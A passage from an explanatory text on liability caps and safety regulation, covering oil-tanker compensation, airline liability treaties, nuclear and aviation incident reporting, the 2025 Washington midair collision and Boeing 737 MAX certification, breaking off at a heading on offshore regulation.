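The original American limit for large tankers was $1,200 per gross ton, covering both cleanup and damages. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit was $120 million, compared with an owner's limit of about $88 million under the present treaty. By 2023, inflation adjustments had raised the American limit to $2,500 per ton for double-hulled tankers, or $250 million for a ship of the same size.

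The limit does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety rule caused the spill. The treaties do not tie liability to regulation in this way. Suppose the 100,000-ton tanker causes a $2 billion spill. Under the original limit, the owner would owe $120 million if it had obeyed the rules, but the full $2 billion if its violation caused the spill. Compliance can therefore save the owner up to $1.88 billion, a much stronger incentive than a normal fine. As with the negligence rule in the earlier example, though, this incentive does not extend to precautions beyond the legal standard, because an owner that already meets the standard has only $120 million at stake.

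Owners of ships above 300 gross tons must get a certificate from the Coast Guard showing that they can pay up to their liability limit. The government can seize a ship that enters American waters without one. Some insurers refused to guarantee payment because victims could then claim against them directly, and specialist guarantors took over much of the business. If the owner refuses a claim or fails to settle it within 90 days, the claimant can turn to a trust fund that Congress finances with a tax on each barrel of oil. The 1990 law allowed the fund to pay up to $1 billion per spill.

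The act also leaves states free to impose unlimited liability of their own. President George H. W. Bush predicted that large shipping companies would respond by leaving the trade to smaller ones with less to lose. The judgment-proof model implies the same shift, because a company whose only asset is the tanker has little more to lose under unlimited liability. The certificate guarantees payment only up to the federal limit, so above that amount victims depend on the owner's assets.

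### Single-ship companies and uninsured tankers

Shipowners commonly put each ship in a separate company. This makes it hard for a creditor to seize a sister ship, as Britain did after the *Torrey Canyon* spill. The group therefore gets much of the protection that the 1851 law offers, even in countries that never had such a law.

The treaties address the problem of single-ship companies by making insurance compulsory. Victims can claim against the insurer even if the company that owned the ship has no money left, or if nobody can work out who controlled the company. But this fails if the ship has no insurance, or has a certificate from an insurer that will not pay.

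Western sanctions have made this more common. Since late 2022, insurers in the countries that cap the price of Russian oil have been allowed to cover shipments of it only if it sells at or below the cap. Sellers who want a higher price have turned to a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. Estimates of its size run from several hundred ships to well over a thousand, depending on the definition. In October 2025, Britain added 44 of these tankers to its sanctions list.

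The uninsured barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached Bonaire, more than 800 kilometres away. The barge had no known flag, and investigators still have not established who owned it. Angolan authorities arrested its tug, the *Solo Creed*, in May 2024 for entering restricted zones around oil fields, but the tug escaped in November. By the end of 2025, claimants had sought $48.5 million from the 1992 Fund.

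For an insured vessel of that size, the owner's insurer would have paid the first $6.2 million, or $27.3 million under the voluntary agreement. After the *Gulfstream* spill, oil receivers in other countries had to cover that share too. Victims still get compensation, which is an achievement of the fund. But the owner paid no premium and has so far paid no damages, and owners who insure their ships have to compete with owners like this one.

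In December 2024 two Russian tankers more than fifty years old, the *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, broke apart in a storm near the Kerch Strait and released several thousand tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Russia told IOPC Funds that workers had cleaned about 1,500 kilometres of coast, but by November 2025 it had not decided whether to apply for compensation. The fund would defer any payment to the Russian government, as it does for any government whose country's oil receivers are more than two years behind on their contributions.

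Sanctions may prevent even a willing insurer from paying for a spill of Russian oil. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* describes the concern that an owner or insurer might fail to set up the required pool of money or be unable to open bank accounts to pay from. The 1992 Fund would then have to cover more of the loss. Sanctions meant to reduce Russia's income can therefore shift the cost of a spill to companies that contribute to the Fund but never bought the oil.

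### Why the airlines' cap faded

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 gave international airlines a bargain similar to the nuclear one. It capped compensation for a passenger's death or injury at 125,000 gold francs, which American courts later converted to about $8,300. In exchange, the airline had to pay unless it proved it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm. Governments wanted to protect a young industry that could not yet get much insurance.

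A 1955 agreement doubled the cap, but the United States still considered it too low and in 1965 gave notice that it would leave the convention. It stayed after airlines agreed to pay up to $75,000 per passenger on flights to, from or through the country. In the 1990s many airlines voluntarily gave up the cap. The Montreal Convention of 1999 then made this change part of a treaty. An airline is now strictly liable for proven losses up to SDR 151,880 per passenger, about $207,000. Its liability above that amount has no cap, but it can avoid paying the excess by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was wholly to blame.

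Insurance helps explain why the Warsaw cap disappeared and the nuclear one did not. If a crash kills 300 passengers and courts award $5 million for each, the bill is $1.5 billion. Insurers will sell an airline that much cover, but they offer a nuclear site only $500 million. Crashes were also frequent enough for insurers to learn what they cost. The Warsaw cap never applied to domestic flights, so American airlines had already faced uncapped claims from most of their passengers for decades. Nobody has comparable experience of running reactors in the United States without a cap.

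The three industries also faced different political pressure over their liability limits. After each major international crash, families discovered how little the treaty allowed them, and many lived in countries with the influence to change it. No accident has come near the American nuclear cap, so the people who would lose from it don't know who they are, unlike the companies that benefit. The tanker limits fall between these cases because large spills have used up the available compensation often enough for governments to raise the limits, but not to abolish them.

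The attacks of September 11, 2001, are the best evidence that the size of the possible loss matters most. They killed people on the ground as well as passengers, and the damage far exceeded what airlines could expect to insure. Insurers gave notice that they would cancel airlines' existing cover for harm to third parties from war and terrorism. Within eleven days, Congress capped the airlines' liability for the attacks at their existing insurance and created a compensation fund. The fund paid victims and their families about $7 billion of public money, and most families took the payments and gave up the right to sue the airlines. The government also sold airlines war-risk insurance until 2014. Once an aviation disaster exceeded what private insurers would cover, Congress quickly adopted the same combination of a liability cap and public money that it had given the nuclear industry in 1957.

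## Reporting accidents and near misses

Governments raised the compensation limits for tanker spills after large spills had used up the money available. Safety regulators need to learn from more than such disasters, because each one does so much harm and the worst accidents hardly ever happen. The estimate behind the nuclear subsidy figures implies that the 94 American reactors will together have one damaged core about every 200 years. Suppose the true rate is far worse, at one for every 500 years that a single reactor runs, or about one every five years across all 94. There would still be a 15 percent chance of no core damage in a decade, so a decade without it is weak evidence of safety.

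Near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not, are much more common. If the first event had a probability *p*₁ of becoming an accident, the second *p*₂, and so on, the number of accidents to expect from *n* events is

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ.

Suppose an industry reports 1,000 events in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an accident. These chances add up to 0.1, so if nothing changes the industry should expect one accident every ten years. It can work this out after the first year, without having had an accident.

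Some reported events matter much more than others. If 990 of 1,000 events each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming an accident and the other ten each had a 1 in 100 chance, the probabilities would add up to about 0.11, and the ten serious events would account for nine-tenths of that sum. An analyst who only counted reports would miss this. The probabilities come from a model of the plant or the airspace, and if the model leaves out a common mistake, many of them will be too low. The sum also leaves out events that nobody reports.

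### Davis-Besse and the nuclear precursor programme

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened and failed to close, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. An instrument made it seem that there was plenty of water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the valve was still open, and they blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, and the fuel was unharmed.

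The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, both investigated. An engineer at the company warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power might have damaged the core, and wanted operators to be told when to leave the emergency pumps running. By March 1979, the company had not sent its customers that instruction. That month, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak.

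Nobody had turned the available information into instructions for other plants. An official inquiry into Three Mile Island concluded that both the utilities and the NRC had to systematically evaluate operating experience across the industry. INPO, through which operators inspect each other, took on part of that work. The NRC set up a programme to study *accident sequence precursors*, events that involve some of the steps leading to core damage.

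A nuclear plant's owner must send the NRC a report, normally within 60 days, after events such as an unplanned reactor shutdown or the loss of a safety system. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), Idaho National Laboratory reviews 100 to 200 reports a year and screens out about 85 percent, which leaves perhaps 15 to 30 for closer study. If the reactor shut down, analysts calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged, given everything that had already gone wrong. If equipment was broken but the reactor kept running, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

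Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and forces the reactor to shut down. Each of two emergency generators has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and if both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the operators will not restore power in time. If these failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000. If one generator was already out for repair, the chance is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. (A shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, could stop both generators, so a realistic model has to allow for common causes.)

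The risk added by broken equipment also depends on how long it stays broken. If a faulty generator raises the yearly chance of core damage from 2 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000 and is fixed after six months, it adds half the yearly increase, or 2 in 100,000.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. If the result is at least 1 in 1,000, it calls the event a significant precursor and reports it to Congress. The storm with one generator under repair would count as a precursor, even if the repair was routine and nobody had done anything wrong. The NRC's precursors for 2024 include failed emergency generators at several plants. At one, FitzPatrick in New York state, an oil leak from a failed gasket caused the failure. The NRC ranks precursors and tests whether they are becoming more or less frequent.

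### Investigating crashes without assigning blame

The agency that investigates American aviation accidents is separate from the one that writes the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and publishes recommendations. The FAA, airlines and manufacturers then decide whether to follow them.

The board does not assign fault or legal liability. Its rules define an investigation as a search for facts with no opposing parties, and federal law bars the use of any part of its accident report in a lawsuit for damages, as the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) explains. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence. These rules give airlines and manufacturers less reason to treat the investigation as the first stage of a trial. The board still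 often names the organisation whose decisions led to a crash.

The board tracks the response to each recommendation and publishes its assessment, but it cannot order anyone to act. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require air tour aircraft in busy areas to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby traffic. It repeated the request in October 2023. In November 2024 the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate and that it would not add to them for the time being.

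### Confidential reports to NASA

Investigators start work after a crash, so people in aviation also need to learn about mistakes that ended harmlessly. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

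The FAA launched a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA. The FAA recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Anyone may report, and people in most aviation jobs do. Of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 percent, private and other general aviation pilots 16 percent, and flight attendants 15 percent. Mechanics, dispatchers and controllers sent about 3 percent each. Controllers also have their own confidential programme at the FAA, which may explain why so few of them write to NASA.

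The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two separate protections for reporters. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. And if the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, it will impose no fine or licence suspension on a person who reported the event, provided that four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
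- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude by mistake and radar records it. If the pilot files a report the next day, the FAA may still put the violation on record, but the pilot keeps flying and pays no fine. If the pilot strayed on purpose, the FAA can impose a penalty, but it has to prove the case without the report. Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential. NASA passes them on with the names attached, sending reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.

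Two analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) read each report within five working days, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can recognise a danger even when the reporter describes it badly. They may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes identifying details, sends the form's name strip back to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. It combines reports of the same event into one record and adds the most useful records to a public database.

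If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can correct it. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received that month, and has sent more than 8,150 since 1976. Many concern small things. After one alert, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and answers requests from investigators and researchers.

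NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The trade publication AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025, and the total has passed 2.3 million. The number of voluntary reports depends partly on how willing people are to write them, so the growth does not show that flying has become more dangerous. When the Air Charter Safety Foundation's own reporting programme recorded a decline, the foundation cautioned that employees might be taking part less. The reports are therefore more useful for learning how things go wrong than how often, and ASRS totals cannot be used in the sum of probabilities to calculate how many crashes to expect.

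### Whether immunity protects wrongdoers

Critics can object that careless pilots escape punishment by filling in a form. Pilots also have a strong incentive to file one after any mistake that radar might have recorded, and they may take less care if they expect to be forgiven, a form of moral hazard.

But without the reports, the FAA would never have heard about most of these mistakes. Suppose 100 pilots make the same error and the FAA detects five of them on its own. Without immunity, it can punish five pilots and learn from five events. If immunity persuades 60 pilots to report, NASA learns from 60 events and the FAA gives up at most five penalties. Deliberate violators and anyone involved in an accident, the people the public would most want punished, get no immunity.

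The FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who report violations may still encourage carelessness, because it covers violations that are careless but not deliberate. Pilots found in violation within the previous five years can't use the waiver, but this limits the problem only among pilots the FAA has already caught. No one can measure the effect on behaviour directly, because violations that are neither reported nor detected leave no record. The case for immunity is strongest where officials would detect few errors themselves, since immunity adds less information when recorders or radar already capture nearly everything.

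### The collision at Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the river with a ceiling of 200 feet near the airport, but the aircraft collided at 278 feet. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the route. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and closer if it flew farther out over the river.

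Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The helicopter's crew had twice reported the jet in sight, but investigators concluded that it did not know a collision was coming.

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), counts 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. That is 390 a month. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The larger figure probably exaggerates the danger, because radar does not show whether the pilots could see each other and were deliberately keeping clear. But even a tiny risk adds up over so many events. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a collision, the expected number of collisions would be 0.15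 over the 39 months, or about one every 21 years.

Pilots and controllers had also sent warnings to several reporting systems:

| Reporting system | Period | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport | Who could see the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and a data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | FAA and the same programme |
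| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | FAA and the same programme |
| NASA's ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None | Army |

Controllers filed 172,518 compulsory reports about the airport's airspace in the period shown, and only 90 described such close calls. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman, told CBS News that the warnings had looked like noise in the data.

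One widely used measure made Washington look safer than average. The measure is how often equipment on airliners issues an instruction to climb or descend because another aircraft is too close. Near the airport, the rate was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But to avoid false alarms, the equipment does not issue these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and helicopters on Route 4 flew far below that height. The measure therefore missed the encounters closest to the runway.

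The FAA had radar data that could have filled the gap. One of its computer systems flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman says that FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision (Homendy, 2026). The reviewers had mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but two aircraft can come dangerously close without breaking any.

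Controllers in the tower did recognise the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. FAA managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also proposed marking the danger spots as "hotspots" on the helicopter pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved that marking for places on the ground.

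The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes in the probable cause the FAA's decision to place the helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The board also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's heavy workload, and the Army's failure to teach pilots how far off their altimeters could be.

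### What a reporting system needs

The FAA had plenty of data but no agreed threshold for concern. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the leader of the NTSB's safety data group, notes that "close encounter" had no standard definition, so analysts had no consistent way to compare airports or to tell whether the problem around Washington was getting worse. The NRC can make these comparisons for reactors because it applies a numerical threshold to every event, although its model may be wrong. The NTSB has now asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition and publish a database of the encounters that meet it. Anyone who writes reporting duties for AI developers also has to decide what counts as an event.

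Legal protection seems to have worked for the tower's controllers, who filed 520 voluntary reports in under 13 years and told investigators that they felt comfortable doing so. It worked less well elsewhere. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The army's reporting system contained no near-miss reports from the area, although military helicopters made 79 percent of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the year before the collision. Half of the flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened had gone above the altitude limit at least once. The army did not know this because it had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data and had received no reports that would have prompted it to check.

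Someone outside the operation also needs to examine the events. An airline can see its own pilots' reports but not a pattern that involves an army unit and a control tower, and an outsider is less likely to treat a familiar risk as normal. NASA is separate from the people who report to it, and the NRC's commissioners insisted in 1998 that the analysis of plant events remain independent of licensing. At Washington, the FAA was largely judging itself, because it designed the helicopter routes, ran the tower and reviewed the encounters. The office it had set up in 2004 to oversee air traffic control independently was still part of the FAA.

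Independent analysts usually lack the power to order changes. NASA can only send alerts, and the NTSB can only make recommendations. For years before the Washington collision, the NTSB had urged wider use of equipment that lets pilots receive other aircraft's broadcast positions. In its simulation of the collision, this equipment first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, compared with the 19 seconds they actually had.

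The FAA has the power to act and has used it since the collision. It began examining helicopter traffic at airports across the country, and told CBS News that close encounters at Las Vegas fell by 30 percent within three weeks of changes there, though this was a short test at one airport. It removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the Washington airport from its charts on March 14, 2025, six weeks after the collision and about twelve years after the near miss that had led controllers to propose the removal.

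## Licences, design rules and the power to stop operation

The FAA could remove part of Route 4 because it controls the airspace. It has similar power over aircraft, since an airline may not carry passengers in an airliner until the agency has approved the design, the factory and the individual aircraft. The agency can withdraw any of these approvals.

A licence applies before anyone is hurt, and it can bind a firm that could never pay for an accident, so safety depends less on the firm's wealth. In the earlier worked example, the firm with $2 billion of assets spent $25 million a year too little on care. Suppose a regulator requires the full $30.6 million of care and closes the plant for a year if inspectors find that the firm has spent less. The plant earns $40 million a year, so a closure costs the owner more than a year of underspending saves. The threat works only if inspectors are likely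 to notice the shortfall and the regulator is willing to close the plant. The regulator also has to know roughly how much care is enough.

### Three approvals for an airliner

The maker first needs a type certificate for the design. It agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that the aircraft meets each one, by analysis, ground tests or test flights. The FAA then issues a production certificate for the factory once it is satisfied that the maker's quality system can turn out copies of the approved design. Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely.

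An accident in January 2024 involved the second and third approvals. A panel covering an unused door opening came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. The factory made the mistake, so no review of the design would have caught it. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

### One in a billion

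FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, ranks failures by their effects and gives a maximum probability for each rank:

| Rank | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
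| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials there put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed one such accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

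10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

The target is sound only if the guess of 100 possible catastrophic failures is about right. An aircraft with 1,000 of them, each as likely as the limit allows, would average one severe accident per million hours from its systems alone.

Manufacturers have to check such a target by calculation, because flying enough hours to test it would take too long. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years to complete a billion hours. Manufacturers list what each system does and work out what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. For each catastrophic outcome they draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces the outcome back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If the failures in a combination are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that they all happen.

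Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and losing both would be catastrophic. If the crew tests the backup just before a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both on that flight is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average, 500 hours will have passed since the last check, so there is a 1 in 200 chance that the backup is already broken. The chance of losing both rises to 1 in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit. Checking every 10 hours would bring it below the limit, and the manufacturer can make that interval a binding condition of the design approval.

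The FAA will not approve an airliner design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however small the calculated probability, unless experts agree that the failure would not happen. Manufacturers must also look for common causes that could disable both a system and its backup, such as one sensor that feeds both or one leak that soaks both. The FAA standardised these criteria across an airliner's systems, including flight controls and engines, in its August 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*.

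### Permission to build and run a reactor

American reactor owners traditionally needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the NRC, reviewed the site and a preliminary design before granting the permit, and the final design before granting the licence. A company could therefore start building with safety questions still open, as the Detroit Edison group did in 1956. That suited a young technology, but regulators might then have to refuse a plant on which the owner had already spent heavily.

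Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence. They settle the design first, then use inspections and tests agreed in advance to show that the finished plant matches it before they can load fuel. The owners of the Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia got their combined licence in February 2012 and permission to load fuel in August 2022. An operating licence lasts 40 years, and owners can apply to renew it for 20 years at a time.

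The NRC can also close a plant that has harmed nobody. In March 1987 it ordered the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down both reactors because control room staff had been sleeping on duty. Neighbours had no damage to sue over. The reactors stayed shut for about two years.

How safe a reactor should be is partly a matter of policy. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to either its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death or their risk of dying of cancer. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the accident goal allowed a plant to add 1 in 2 million. The NRC's staff mostly work with a figure that is easier to calculate, one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Across 94 reactors, that would mean one about every 106 years. (The earlier subsidy figures used an estimate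 of one per 19,000 years of operation, about half this rate.) The NRC uses the goals to decide which rules are worth having, not as legal limits for each plant.

Analysts compare a plant with these figures through a *probabilistic risk assessment*. It resembles the storm calculation in the precursor programme, but it also estimates how often each kind of trouble will start. Suppose the plant in that example loses outside power once in 20 years. If the chances that its two generators fail and that the operators do not restore power in time are the same as before, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

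1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10,

or 2 in a million. Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance that one shared fault disables both generators. The total rises to 7 in a million, most of it from the shared fault. An analyst adds up many such sequences to get a figure for the whole plant, and can then estimate how much radiation would escape and whom it would harm.

The first large study of this kind, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, appeared in 1975. It found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break designers had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved both. Before the accident, a review panel had concluded that the method was useful but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The method has thus been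 better at finding a plant's weak points than at reliably estimating its total risk.

### What the calculations assume

A fault tree or risk assessment includes only failures that someone has thought of. Suppose a flood big enough to cut outside power and drown both generators reaches the plant in the example once in 1,000 years, and the operators then can't restore power in time. The yearly chance of core damage is now about 1 in 1,000, which is more than 140 times the previous total and ten times the NRC's working figure. An assessment that left out the flood would greatly understate the risk, even if all its other numbers were right.

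Failure probabilities are also hard to estimate for software. Engineers can measure how often pumps fail by running a thousand of them until they break, but software does not wear out. If two computers run the same faulty program, both will make the same mistake in the same situation, so the second offers no protection against it. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it relies on *development assurance*, a process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. This gives confidence in how the system was built, which is less direct than evidence of how often it fails.

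The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors. An aircraft maker may assume in its analysis that the crew will respond correctly to a warning, provided the warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew. The FAA's list of external events that makers must consider, such as lightning and bird strikes, leaves out sabotage and other deliberate acts.

Finally, the analysis covers only one design. A maker that modifies an approved aircraft must at least assess how the change affects the original safety case, because even a small change may affect systems that nobody meant to alter. These assumptions are usually reasonable for valves, pumps and wiring that engineers have used for decades, but they failed for software on the 737 MAX and for the tsunami at Fukushima.

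### Double hulls and port inspections

Governments have regulated tankers more simply, with a rule about how to build the ship. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires new tankers in American waters to have two hulls, about two metres apart on a large ship. If a rock tears only the outer hull, the cargo stays aboard. An inspector can check for a second hull without estimating probabilities.

A second hull can prevent a spill or make it smaller after a breach, as PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors the oil trade in Prince William Sound, points out. It does not stop a ship from running aground. Oil & Gas Journal reports that the National Research Council compared 17 tanker designs and found none that was best in every kind of accident, though the double hull was among the best for its cost. In accidents that the U.S. Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, double hulls reduced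 the average spill size by 62 percent for tanker ships but only 20 percent for tank barges.

These benefits arrived slowly because the law let owners keep existing ships for up to 25 years. If owners replaced single-hull tankers at an even pace, a fifth of the fleet would have double hulls after five years, and the average tanker spill would be only about 12 percent smaller. Double hulls therefore cannot explain much of the fall in American spillage between 1991 and 1995. The National Academies attributed the fall to several causes, including greater awareness among owners and operators, who by then also faced stricter liability under the 1990 law. Other countries adopted the double-hull rule by treaty in 1992, and brought forward the phase-out of single-hull tankers after large spills off Europe from the *Erika* in 1999 and the *Prestige* in 2002.

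Ships also need checking after they are built. Owners can choose where to register a ship, and some registries enforce very little, so ports inspect ships too. European maritime authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships since 1982. Inspectors can hold a ship in port until its owner repairs a dangerous defect, and authorities can ban a ship after repeated detentions. Losing a week's freight income may be a more credible threat than a lawsuit to an owner whose only asset is the tanker.

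However, private classification societies, which shipowners hire to certify their ships, do much of the detailed inspection. The *Erika* had valid certificates from the Italian society RINA when it broke in two off Brittany. French courts later convicted RINA and the oil company Total. Port inspectors also have no power over a ship that avoids their ports, as tankers in the shadow fleet can.

### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

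The FAA similarly authorises some of an aircraft maker's employees to judge, on its behalf, whether the company's designs meet the rules. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the agency, told senators in March 2019 that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. The company's engineers also know the aircraft best. But Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the five main factors that congressional investigators identified.

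The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the old certificate instead of seeking a new one. The MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used data from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

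On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the 737 MAX's MCAS software on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, counteracted the software more than 20 times and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed less than five months later.

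The FAA's ban on single failures should have ruled out MCAS, which could crash the aircraft when one sensor broke, but the ban applied only to failures that the maker had ranked as catastrophic. Boeing had ranked an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two ranks lower, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Yet one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Because the ranking was too low, Boeing could follow the rules in the rest of its analysis and still get a dangerous design approved.

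The ranking also affected how closely the FAA looked at MCAS. Good Morning America quotes the committee's finding that Boeing failed to class MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, so lack of information was only part of the problem.

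The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told airlines how pilots should respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, took this as proof that the system was fundamentally flawed, while the FAA's new head, Stephen Dickson, maintained that it was not broken. The staff's argument is more convincing, because an aircraft model that met the rules crashed twice for the same reason within two years of entering service.

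Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act a month later. The act kept delegation but had the FAA approve the individuals who do the delegated work, made it an offence for managers to interfere with them, and required makers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Under the 2024 guide to system safety, which carries out one part of the act, makers are to document failure modes and pilot response times clearly, and to verify that crews will notice a warning and can respond in time.

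In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it began letting the company issue them again in alternate weeks. The agency still depends on Boeing for most of what it knows about a new design.

### The offshore regulator before Deepwater Horizon

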